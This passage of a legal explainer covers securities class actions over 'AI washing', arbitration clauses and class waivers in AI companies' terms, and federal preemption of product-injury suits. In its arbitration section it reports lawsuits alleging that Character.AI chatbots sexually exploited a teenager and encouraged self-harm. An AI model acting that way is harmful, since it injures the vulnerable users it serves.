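SLUSA can also bar claims about how a broker carries out trades. In *Zola v. TD Ameritrade*, customers alleged that the broker sent their orders to the trading venues that paid it most, instead of those offering the best terms. They sued for breach of contract and fiduciary duty, among other things. A federal trial court in Nebraska held that SLUSA barred the claims, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

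A class action over a software error that nobody hid or misdescribed should fall outside SLUSA because it does not allege deception. But clients usually chose the program because of what the firm told them about it. If they include those statements in the complaint, the firm can argue that the case is about deception.

### Suits over exaggerated AI claims

People who bought shares because a company exaggerated its AI can still bring a federal class action. Lawyers call such exaggeration "AI washing". *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) counts 51 AI-related securities class actions filed from 2020 through 2025, 33 of which alleged AI washing. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) uses a broader definition and counts 87 from 2021 through March 2026. Of those, 67 concerned demand for AI products or the revenue from them, 37 alleged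 AI washing, and many involved both.

Plaintiffs filed 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as the 16 filed in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). These suits made up 13 percent of the main category of securities class actions but 73 percent of the drop in market value that followed the alleged disclosures. That drop reflects the companies' size and how far their shares fell, and any damages are usually much smaller.

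The 1995 act requires these plaintiffs to identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant misled investors knowingly or recklessly. They generally cannot demand company documents until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so many rely on former employees for inside facts. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes a suit in Connecticut that survived because former employees said that the health-data platform the company had praised never existed.

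The act also gives forecasts a safe harbor. A company is generally not liable for a prediction that turns out wrong if it gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff cannot show that the company knew the prediction was false. "Our model will double revenue next year" may qualify, while "our model already runs without human help" does not, because it describes the present. The safe harbor does not cover statements made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

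Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined all nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related securities suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Judges dismissed at least part of every case, but at least two cases survived in part. Nine rulings are too few to reliably estimate what share of AI suits survive. The article concludes that AI suits did no better than other securities suits. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that dismissals of securities suits as a whole fell slightly in the first half of 2026.

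The rulings depended on the companies' exact words. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had called its cars "fully driverless". A judge in Michigan dismissed the claim over that phrase because the companies had disclosed that remote staff could assist the cars. He let shareholders pursue their claim over the chief executive's statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", which investors could take to mean no human involvement. A claim over GigaCloud's statement that it used complex AI software also survived. Employees had told the plaintiff's lawyers that the company relied on manual calculations. Tesla won dismissal because the plaintiffs had no specific facts showing that its cars could not drive without intervention when Elon Musk said they could.

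Investors' suits may be less likely to be dismissed when the company's statements use technical language. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Law360, 2026) describes a self-driving case in which investors could keep suing over the statement that the cars met an engineering standard for autonomy, but not over plain-English versions of the same statement. The judge was not ready to decide so early in the case whether the cars met the standard.

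A dismissal is not always final. In 2026 a judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit accusing the data company Innodata of rebranding its old business as AI, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm*. Suits that survive dismissal have mostly settled for modest sums. Shah and colleagues found eight settlements by January 2026, with a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. The largest of the eight settlements was $189 million.

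### Arbitration between companies and shareholders

SLUSA left buyers and sellers with the federal class action, but since 2025 some of them can lose that option too. A company going public needs the SEC to declare its registration statement effective, and for decades the agency made clear it would object to terms forcing shareholders into arbitration. The investment firm Carlyle dropped such a term in 2012 after the SEC resisted.

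On September 17, 2025, the SEC reversed its position and concluded that mandatory arbitration clauses do not conflict with federal securities law, the National Law Review reports. The agency will no longer hold up a registration statement just because the company has such a clause, according to Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, later called the change one of the first steps in his plan to "make IPOs great again".

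SpaceX, a rocket company that the Washington Examiner also describes as an AI rival of Anthropic (*AI giant Anthropic files to go public*), went public in June 2026. It was the first major company to use the new policy in an IPO, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026). Its bylaws send shareholders' disputes first to the Texas Business Court, a state court. Only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 act, including Rule 10b-5 claims, so the bylaws send those to arbitration. Claims under the 1933 act about the IPO stay in the Business Court, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The bylaws ban class actions in every forum and waive jury trials.

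Under these terms, someone who buys SpaceX shares because of a false statement about its AI would be in nearly the same position as Dabit's holders. The buyer would still have a federal fraud claim but would have to arbitrate it alone, and SLUSA bars most class actions under state law. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that the provisions could limit shareholders' claims. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of investors objected that the terms remove the kind of lawsuit needed to remedy widespread harm.

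Public enforcement might not make up for the loss of private suits. In 2024, class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors and SEC enforcement returned $345 million, according to *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*, by Labaton. Labaton is a law firm that brings such class actions, so it has an interest in the comparison. Defenders of arbitration can cite the complaints Congress heard in 1995 about suits filed mainly to force a settlement.

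Courts may still refuse to enforce the terms. People who buy shares through a broker never sign the company's bylaws, so they can argue that they did not agree to arbitrate. The Federal Arbitration Act supports the ban on class actions in arbitration, so the ban is easier to defend there than in the Business Court.

State law may decide how far mandatory arbitration of shareholder claims spreads. In 2025 Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, amended its corporate statute to require companies that restrict where shareholders can sue to allow suits in at least one Delaware court. Many lawyers read this as a ban on mandatory arbitration, though a company could argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides it. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock expect arbitration to change how states compete for incorporations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on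 Delaware's Newest Dilemma* (2026).

Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* reports that Anthropic set a price range in November 2026 for an IPO meant to raise about $61 billion. Anthropic was founded as a Delaware corporation, and a Delaware company that copied SpaceX's terms would probably have to defend them against the 2025 amendment or reincorporate in another state.

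## 1984 to 2026: arbitration clauses and class-action waivers

The Federal Arbitration Act, which a company might use to override Delaware's limits on shareholder arbitration, began as a law for merchants. American judges had long refused to enforce promises to arbitrate, so a trader who had agreed to let an arbitrator settle a dispute over a shipment could still go to court. In 1925 trade groups persuaded Congress to make those promises binding. Section 2 of the act makes a written arbitration agreement "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" except on grounds that would let a court cancel any contract, such as fraud or unconscionability (terms too one-sided for a judge to enforce). This exception, called a savings clause, preserves these state contract-law defenses.

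### How the act reached consumers

For decades, most lawyers understood the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 as a procedural rule for federal courts. In *Southland Corp. v. Keating* (1984), owners of 7-Eleven stores had sued the chain's franchisor in California, and the state's highest court had held that California's franchise law guaranteed them a court hearing even if their contracts required arbitration. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal act binds state courts too and overrides state laws requiring a court hearing for particular claims. Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that Congress had never meant the act to apply in state courts. In 1995 the Court applied *Southland* to a homeowner's termite-protection contract, overriding an Alabama statute that made arbitration clauses unenforceable. After that, almost any consumer contract could include an enforceable arbitration clause.

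Antonio Jackson sued his employer for race discrimination and argued that his arbitration agreement was unconscionable under Nevada law. The agreement contained a delegation clause, which left that question to the arbitrator. In *Rent-A-Center, West, Inc. v. Jackson* (2010), the Court held 5–4 that a judge must enforce a delegation clause unless the plaintiff challenges that clause specifically. Nevada's rule against unconscionable contracts still applied, but an arbitrator would decide whether the agreement violated it, and the arbitrator's own authority depended on that decision.

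AT&T charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California courts usually refused to enforce a class waiver in a standard consumer contract if the company had allegedly cheated many customers out of small sums. In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), the Court held, again by five to four, that the federal act preempts this rule. Justice Scalia reasoned that class procedures make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for defendants, who have almost no right of appeal, so a state that insists on them obstructs Congress's purpose. Justice Breyer answered that California applied the same rule to class waivers in contracts without arbitration clauses, so the rule was a ground for canceling any contract. His reading seems closer to the words of section 2.

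*Concepcion* is a case of obstacle preemption, but federal law did not replace the state rule it displaced. When federal law displaces a state rule on pesticide labels, a federal agency has at least approved a label. The arbitration act, by contrast, contains no rule about billing. A state can still forbid deceptive charges, but it cannot guarantee customers a collective way to sue over them.

The Court also rejected two arguments based on federal law. In *American Express Co. v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), merchants had antitrust claims worth at most $38,549 each, and the expert analysis they needed would have cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. They argued that courts should not enforce a class waiver that makes a federal right too expensive to use. The Court held that the antitrust laws do not guarantee an affordable way to prove a claim. In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis*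 (2018), employees with wage claims relied on a labor statute that protects workers who act together. The Court held that this protection does not override a class waiver.

### A $40 overcharge and a million customers

Suppose an AI subscription service wrongly charges a million customers $40 each, and a customer must pay $200 to file for arbitration, which she gets back only if she wins. With a 70 percent chance of winning, she can expect to lose $32 (0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $200), not counting her time. Even if she were certain to win, no lawyer would take the case for a share of $40.

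If one in 10,000 customers files anyway and all 100 win, the company repays $4,000. It might spend another $500,000 on fees and lawyers, but it still keeps more than $39 million of the $40 million it took. In a class action that settled for half the loss, the company would pay $20 million. If the lawyers took a quarter, each customer would get $15, which is poor compensation, but the company would have far more reason to check its billing.

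The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2015 arbitration study is the best evidence on how many people file arbitration claims. It covered six markets, including credit cards and payday loans, and found about 616 cases a year at the largest arbitration provider, the American Arbitration Association (AAA). Only about 25 a year involved consumers' claims of $1,000 or less. Among cases filed in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators ruled on the consumer's claims in 158 and gave some relief in 32 of them (20 percent). Many others settled, on terms the bureau could not see. Over five years, by contrast, class settlements paid at least 34 million consumers $1.1 billion, about $32 each. The bureau banned class waivers in many financial contracts in 2017, and Congress repealed the ban within months.

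Cheaper legal help could make small claims worth pursuing individually. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, imagine a traveler whose airline owes him $50 for a canceled flight. He will not pay a lawyer $500 to recover it, but he might pay an AI legal adviser $10. The adviser can be wrong fairly often and still be worth using, unless a court penalizes him for citing cases that the AI invented. Even when a waiver prevents customers from suing together, thousands of them could still use the same software to file individual claims.

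### Mass arbitration

Before such software existed, some lawyers had already found a way to file thousands of claims. Many companies had promised to pay most of the arbitration fees to make their clauses look fair. Plaintiffs' firms advertised for clients online and filed their claims all at once. In February 2020 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers who said it had misclassified them as contractors. At $1,900 a case, DoorDash owed about $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, after receiving some 75,000 demands from Echo users who said its Alexa assistant had recorded them without permission.

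Some companies refused to pay the arbitration fees. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Chicago overturned an order requiring Samsung to pay about $4 million in fees for some 35,000 claimants. The documentary streaming service CuriosityStream failed to pay the fees in a mass arbitration over its customers' viewing histories. When customers then brought a proposed class action on the same legal theories, a federal judge in Maryland held that the company could still send them to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *CuriosityStream Can Arbitrate Consumers' Video Privacy Claims* (2025). California law, by contrast, lets customers go to court if the company pays late. The state's supreme court ruled in 2025 that the Federal Arbitration Act does not preempt this rule, though it excused companies whose lateness was not willful, grossly negligent or fraudulent.

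Other companies rewrote their terms. Some switched arbitration providers, which led to disputes over which version of the terms applied. Bloomberg Law's *HBO Max Gets Mixed Ruling on Arbitration of User Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that a court sent three HBO Max customers to the new provider, National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), and two to the AAA. The five were among thousands of consumers represented by the same law firm. Ticketmaster's new terms let the results of a few test cases control the claims of customers who had taken no part in them. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce those terms in 2024.

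OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) contain a milder version. If 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, NAM groups them in batches of up to 50. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. If the company pays $2,000 per set, 5,000 claimants cost it $200,000 instead of $10 million. Batching also saves claimants money, but it removes most of the financial pressure on the company that made mass arbitration work.

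### What AI companies' terms require

Not all leading developers use arbitration. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) send disputes to the state or federal courts of San Francisco and contain no class waiver. Character.AI, the chatbot service in the *Garcia* case, requires arbitration before the provider JAMS, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service*. Terms.Law, a site that grades such contracts for fairness, gives Character.AI's a C-minus, OpenAI's a C-plus and Anthropic's a B. The $100 cap in the table comes from *Testimony of A.F* (2025), a statement to the Senate by a Texas mother suing Character.AI over harm to her son.

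| Company | Where disputes go | Class waiver | Most a customer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration (NAM) | Yes | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | San Francisco courts | No | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Character.AI | Arbitration (JAMS) | Yes | $100, in the contract A.F. describes |

Google requires individual arbitration for devices and subscriptions bought from its online store.

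OpenAI's clause covers claims that arose before the terms existed. Customers can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and they can still use small claims court. Probably few read the terms closely enough to opt out, but having the option helps OpenAI defend the clause. Orrick (2025), a law firm, describes a ruling under California law that an arbitration agreement was not unconscionable because users had 30 days to leave it. Unlike Jackson's employer, OpenAI lets courts decide whether the clause is enforceable. If a court struck down part of the section in a way that allowed class proceedings, the whole section would lapse. OpenAI would then face a class action in court rather than in arbitration, where it could hardly appeal.

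The caps may matter more than the choice of forum. A customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. The man whose AI agent cost him nearly 4,000 euros at Davos would recover only a small part of that under either contract. California law governs both contracts, and both companies apply their caps only as far as the law permits. In 2025 the state's supreme court held that a contract cannot cap damages for willful injury. A customer who can prove only ordinary carelessness has a weaker argument against the cap.

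### Jeffery Battle's Microsoft account

Jeffery Battle of Laurel, Maryland, found that Microsoft's Bing search engine and its Copilot chatbot were confusing him with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. He sued without a lawyer, claiming libel, negligence and product liability. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent him to arbitration because he had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003.

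Microsoft's services agreement defined a dispute "as broad as it can be" and covered Bing and Copilot. Microsoft said Battle had to click "Next" to accept each update and last did so on October 12, 2023, three months after he sued. The court noted that an earlier version of the agreement contained the same arbitration clause and that Battle had not seriously answered Microsoft's arguments. He could have rejected changes to the clause, but only by mailing a signed notice within 30 days. The court paused the case without deciding whether Microsoft had defamed him. BCLP's *AI and Your Business Libel Risks* notes that the outcome may never become public.

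Battle's injury had little to do with his account, since anyone who searched for his name could have seen the false statement even if he had never used a Microsoft product. Someone without an account could have brought the same kind of claim before a jury.

### People the clause does not cover

A company generally cannot make someone arbitrate without an agreement, so bystanders can sue in court. So can a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI tool, unless he agreed to arbitrate when he applied. A customer may also be able to sue over something unconnected with her own use of a service. Adenike Matthew-Ajayi had an Airbnb account when she fell at a birthday party in a place her sister had booked. A federal magistrate judge refused to send her claim to arbitration, reasoning that she had agreed to arbitrate a different matter (Bloomberg Law, *Airbnb Arbitration Bid Fails After Woman Falls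 at Party Spot*, 2024). The judge in Battle's case might also have asked whether the agreement covered his claim, but Microsoft's clause named the services he complained about.

When a user dies, whether their arbitration clause binds the family depends on the state. In a wrongful-death suit, relatives seek compensation for their own losses, such as the dead person's income. Texas courts treat this claim as derived from the victim's rights, so the victim's arbitration clause binds the family. Courts in Ohio and Missouri treat it as the relatives' own claim and let them sue in court. If a man killed himself after talking to a chatbot, his family could have a jury trial or a private hearing, depending on the state.

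Children can usually disown their contracts. This could protect many chatbot users, since OpenAI accepts customers from age 13 with a parent's permission, but recent rulings make the right harder to use. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, decided in December 2025, a girl disowned all her contracts with a company. The judge applied *Rent-A-Center* and held that the arbitrator must decide whether she could, because she had challenged the contract as a whole instead of the delegation clause (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025, *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*).

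Companies can also get a parent's agreement. In February 2026 a federal court in California ruled on a suit by two parents and their daughter, who said the gaming platform Roblox had secretly recorded the girl's interactions. The *Roblox arbitration order* quotes a purchase screen on which the buyer accepted the terms and confirmed that they were an adult and the account owner's parent or guardian. The law firm Vedder's summary, *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors*, recommends the decision as a guide for companies.

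### Character.AI and the Texas families

In December 2024, A.F. and another Texas parent sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. A.F. alleged that chatbots had sexually exploited her teenage son and encouraged him to harm himself. The defendants asked for arbitration, and Google and the founders argued that the terms bound the parents, who had not signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration in April 2025 in a brief order without written reasons, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025).

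A.F. told senators that her son had supposedly accepted the contract at 15. By her account, the company warned the family that they would face years of appeals unless they agreed to arbitrate, then refused to take part after they filed to void the contract. In October one of the two families told the court that it had won a partial award from an arbitrator (Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025)). The arbitrator had reportedly found that the claims fell outside the clause, and a magistrate judge let that family's case resume in court more than ten months after it began, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). In January 2026 Law360 reported that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle suits over injuries to young users.

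A company can sometimes invoke a clause in someone else's contract. ChatGPT subscribers have brought a proposed class action accusing Microsoft of using a cloud-computing deal with OpenAI to inflate ChatGPT's price. Microsoft accuses them of dodging the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). At a hearing in April 2026, the judge did not indicate how he would rule (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). If Microsoft succeeds, suppliers and partners of AI developers will have a model for avoiding class actions by people with whom they have no contract.

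### Speed, cost and secrecy

Defenders of arbitration say that it is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit and that a customer can manage without a lawyer. OpenAI's terms provide for video hearings, and the company promises not to seek attorneys' fees unless a claim is frivolous. AT&T's clause in *Concepcion* guaranteed at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than the company's last settlement offer. In a 2020 study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the consultancy ndp analytics found that consumers won 44 percent of the arbitrations they brought that ended in an award, compared with 30 percent of similar court cases. It also found that arbitration was about four months faster.

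That win rate is more than double the consumer bureau's 20 percent, partly because the two studies counted different kinds of cases. Neither study includes customers who never file because their claims are too small. Arbitration may well be the better process for someone with a $30,000 loss and good documents, but a faster hearing is of little use to a million people who were each overcharged $40.

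Serious injuries raise a different concern, since a claim worth millions is worth bringing even in arbitration. An arbitrator's decision binds only the parties, and outsiders often never see it. Judges have ruled on whether betting apps are products because those cases stayed in court, where other judges could read the rulings and disagree. If most claims against AI companies went to arbitration, each injured person would have to argue again about whether a chatbot is a product, usually without knowing how earlier arbitrators had decided, while the company's lawyers would know.

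### The exception for sexual assault and harassment

Congress made an exception in March 2022. The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act lets a person who alleges either kind of misconduct disregard an arbitration clause or class waiver agreed to beforehand. A judge decides whether the act applies, even if the contract gives that question to the arbitrator. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, for job applicants, accordingly leaves disputes about the act to the courts. The act covers only assault and harassment, though some lawmakers would void arbitration clauses and class waivers in every consumer contract.

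It is unclear whether the act helps someone like A.F.'s son. Its definition of sexual assault requires a physical act. It leaves the definition of harassment to other federal, state or tribal law, most of which concerns workplaces, schools and housing. A California statute also covers some business and professional relationships, which might include a company and its customer. A family would still have to persuade a judge that a chatbot's messages count as harassment by the company that runs it. Many federal judges have held that one valid harassment claim keeps the whole case out of arbitration, including any negligence and product claims.

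## 1992 to 2026: federal safety rules displace state injury claims

A product claim that stays out of arbitration can still fail in court because a federal agency has approved the product or its label. Whether it fails depends on the wording of the federal statute and on what the agency decided. The Supreme Court has worked out the rules one product at a time since 1992.

### Cigarettes and pacemakers

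Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family said the cigarette companies had failed to warn her and had lied about the danger. In their defense, the companies cited two federal statutes that dictated the warning on each pack. The first, passed in 1965, stopped states from requiring any other "statement" about smoking and health. The second, passed in 1969, replaced that provision with a ban on any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health that applied to cigarette advertising.

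In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the Court held that the 1965 wording affected only warnings ordered by legislatures and regulators. The 1969 wording also reached some injury suits, since a court that makes a company pay for a missing warning is imposing a requirement too. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, asked whether the clause covered the legal duty behind each claim. It covered a duty to put stronger warnings in advertisements, but the claims for deliberate fraud survived because the duty not to deceive people is not specific to smoking. Three justices would have barred none of the claims and two would have barred them all, so Stevens's position decided the case.

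Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones for a device. A new high-risk device could reach the market in two ways. Premarket approval is a full review of safety and effectiveness by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Clearance, or the 510(k) process, requires only that the device be substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an approval and 20 on a clearance. The part that failed in Lohr's pacemaker had gone through clearance, and the FDA had warned Medtronic not to describe it as approved.

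In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue over her pacemaker lead. The FDA had cleared the lead because it resembled older ones, and had never formally reviewed its design for safety. The Court also held that a state may award damages for breach of a duty that matches a federal one, which lawyers call a parallel claim.

### Airbags, propellers and seat belts

Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord without an airbag when she crashed. The federal vehicle safety act has a preemption clause and a savings clause, which says that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Court read the two clauses together and held that the preemption clause did not cover injury suits. Geier still lost, by five votes to four, because her suit conflicted with a federal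 rule and a savings clause does not preserve such suits.

The Department of Transportation had required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some cars of that year. It wanted manufacturers to try several devices and introduce them gradually, partly because the public had rebelled against an earlier system that in effect forced people to buckle up. A verdict that every Accord needed an airbag would have defeated this plan.

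Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 when she fell from a ski boat and the propeller struck her. Her husband argued that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had decided in 1990 not to require guards, after an advisory group studied them for 18 months. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, the 2002 opinion published by FindLaw, explains that the Coast Guard had found too little accident data to justify a national rule and no guard that suited every boat. It had not concluded that boats were better off without guards. The Supreme Court therefore unanimously let a jury decide whether this motor needed one.

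The Court limited *Geier* further in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while wearing a lap belt in the back of a minivan. Federal rules let manufacturers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt at her seat. Regulators had allowed the choice mainly because shoulder belts there would have cost too much for the benefit, and the Court unanimously allowed the suit. After *Williamson*, a choice that regulators give manufacturers blocks a claim only if preserving that choice was an important aim of the rule.

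### A weedkiller and a heart catheter

The label on Dow's weedkiller Strongarm recommended it wherever peanuts are grown. Twenty-nine Texas farmers said it had stunted their crops because their soil was too alkaline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered the product, but in 1979 the agency had stopped checking whether most pesticides worked.

The federal pesticide act forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the act did not bar Texas farmers' claims about a pesticide's design, manufacture and testing. Those claims did not concern labeling, even if losing would have prompted Dow to change its label. The farmers' claims about the label could survive if the Texas duty was equivalent to the federal ban on "misbranded" pesticides, meaning those with false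 labels or without necessary warnings. The Court sent that question back to the appeals court.

In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Riegel's coronary artery to ten atmospheres, two more than its label allowed, and it burst. The catheter had full premarket approval from the FDA. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against Riegel's widow by eight votes to one. The FDA had reviewed the device for safety, and Medtronic needed its permission to make any change to the design or label that affected safety. The Court held that approval therefore set federal requirements for the catheter, and that a New York jury could not add to them. Patients could still bring "parallel" claims, which use state law to seek damages for violations of federal requirements, but the Court declined to consider whether the Riegels had one.

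### Brand-name and generic drugs

Congress wrote no preemption clause for injury suits over prescription drugs, so drug companies have to argue that preemption is implied. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her right forearm after a clinician injected the antinausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein and the drug entered an artery. A Vermont jury found the drug's FDA-approved label inadequate and set her damages at $7.4 million.

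In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld the judgment 6–3. FDA rules allowed Wyeth, the manufacturer, to strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, and no evidence showed that the agency would have refused. The Court gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 announcement that suits like Levine's interfered with the agency's work, because the FDA had reversed its long-standing position without inviting comment or giving good reasons.

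A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name version, so its manufacturer cannot strengthen a warning alone. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five to four that federal law therefore barred state failure-to-warn claims against generic manufacturers, because they could not comply with both. *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), also five to four, extended the reasoning to design claims, since a generic manufacturer cannot change the active ingredient either. Karen Bartlett had won about $21 million after a generic painkiller destroyed much of her skin. The appeals court had said the company could have obeyed both laws by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a company could avoid almost any conflict between state and federal law that way. A patient's right to sue can now depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the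 brand-name or the generic version.

*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) concerned the osteoporosis drug Fosamax. Merck had proposed a warning about fractures, and the FDA had rejected its wording. The Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides whether such a rejection defeats a state injury claim. To defeat the claim, the manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told it that it would not approve the warning.

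| Year and product | What federal authorities had done | Could the claim proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, cigarettes | Dictated the warning | In part |
| 1996, pacemaker part | Found it similar to older parts | Yes |
| 2000, car without airbag | Chosen a gradual mix of restraints | No |
| 2002, boat motor | Declined to require guards | Yes |
| 2005, weedkiller harming crops | Approved the label without testing whether the product worked | Design claim yes; label claim sent back |
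| 2008, heart catheter | Approved the device as safe and effective | No |
| 2009, brand-name drug | Approved a label the company could strengthen | Yes |
| 2011, lap belt | Allowed a cheaper option | Yes |
| 2011 and 2013, generic drugs | Required a copy of the brand-name drug | No |
| 2019, brand-name drug | Rejected a proposed warning | Sent back |

### Why Roundup's label was a federal requirement

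John Durnell's case over Roundup and cancer involved the same pesticide act as the peanut farmers' suit, but Durnell, like the Riegels, was challenging a safety judgment that an agency had actually made. Both sides agreed that a state-law duty to warn is a labeling requirement, but they disagreed about what federal law required.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), relied on how the EPA registers pesticides. The agency must determine that a label contains every warning necessary to protect health. The manufacturer must then use that label, needs permission to change its safety warnings, and risks civil and criminal penalties if it sells the product with a different label. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, so federal law required Monsanto to sell it without the warning that Missouri law, as the jury applied it, required.

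Durnell argued that both laws required the same thing, adequate warnings. Kavanaugh thought this compared them "at far too high a level of generality". The act displaces state requirements that differ from those imposed "under" it, and he read "under" to include the EPA's decisions about particular labels as well as the general ban on misbranding.

He called *Riegel* "dispositive" because the preemption clauses were nearly identical and both agencies reviewed safety before sale and controlled later changes. He reasoned that if the FDA's approval of a catheter created requirements, the EPA's approval of a label did too. He distinguished *Bates* because the EPA had never checked whether Strongarm worked, while it had repeatedly examined whether glyphosate, the weedkilling ingredient in Roundup, causes cancer. The EPA reviewed glyphosate again after the International Agency for Research on Cancer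 classified it as a probable carcinogen, and still considered it unlikely to cause cancer. A federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, but the agency never required a warning.

Kavanaugh pointed out that, after approval, manufacturers must report new information about harm, the EPA must review each registration every 15 years, and anyone can petition the agency and challenge its answer in court. These procedures do not compensate people who already have cancer.

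### Justice Jackson's answer

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the majority had chosen the wrong federal requirement. In her view, federal law required adequate warnings, and Missouri's duty matched that requirement. It is illegal to sell a misbranded pesticide even if the EPA has registered it and approved its label. Under the act, registration is only prima facie (rebuttable) evidence that a label complies, and it is never a defense to a charge of misbranding.

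Jackson gave an example involving Roundup. In 1999 the EPA approved a label that did not warn users that the product could leak onto them, and soon afterwards it penalized Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. The government's lawyer had told the Court that the EPA does not penalize companies for using approved labels. Kavanaugh relied on that statement and did not discuss Jackson's example.

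Jackson also argued that the Court would have had no reason in 2005 to send back the farmers' label claims if approval settled the matter. She added that the device statute in *Riegel* has no provision like the one denying pesticide companies a defense. The EPA had also let companies add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval at least six times, once for a subsidiary of Monsanto's parent company, Bayer. Kavanaugh replied that even if Monsanto could have added a warning, the EPA had not required one, so a state that required one would be adding a requirement.

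Jackson's reading fits the earlier pesticide case better. The majority's reading avoids making a company pay damages for using a label the EPA told it to use, which is a real concern if the company hid nothing from the agency.

Hjelmaas writes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the ruling effectively ends the main theory in thousands of Roundup suits. Under *Bates*, the clause still does not cover claims that the product itself was badly designed, though the Court left open whether implied preemption could bar a suit like Durnell's. States can still ban a pesticide entirely, so Missouri's legislature could prohibit the sale of Roundup even though a Missouri jury cannot award damages for the lack of a warning on its label.

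### Floors, ceilings and what the agency decided

Scholars often describe a federal standard as a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets states, including their juries, demand more, while a ceiling also sets the maximum. The law professor William Buzbee argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that mistakes in a ceiling are harder to fix. A state can correct a federal floor that is too low, but only the federal government can correct a ceiling that is wrong or has been distorted by industry lobbying, and agencies are often slow to revisit old decisions. Jackson made the related point that lawsuits give companies a reason to look for new dangers and update their warnings.

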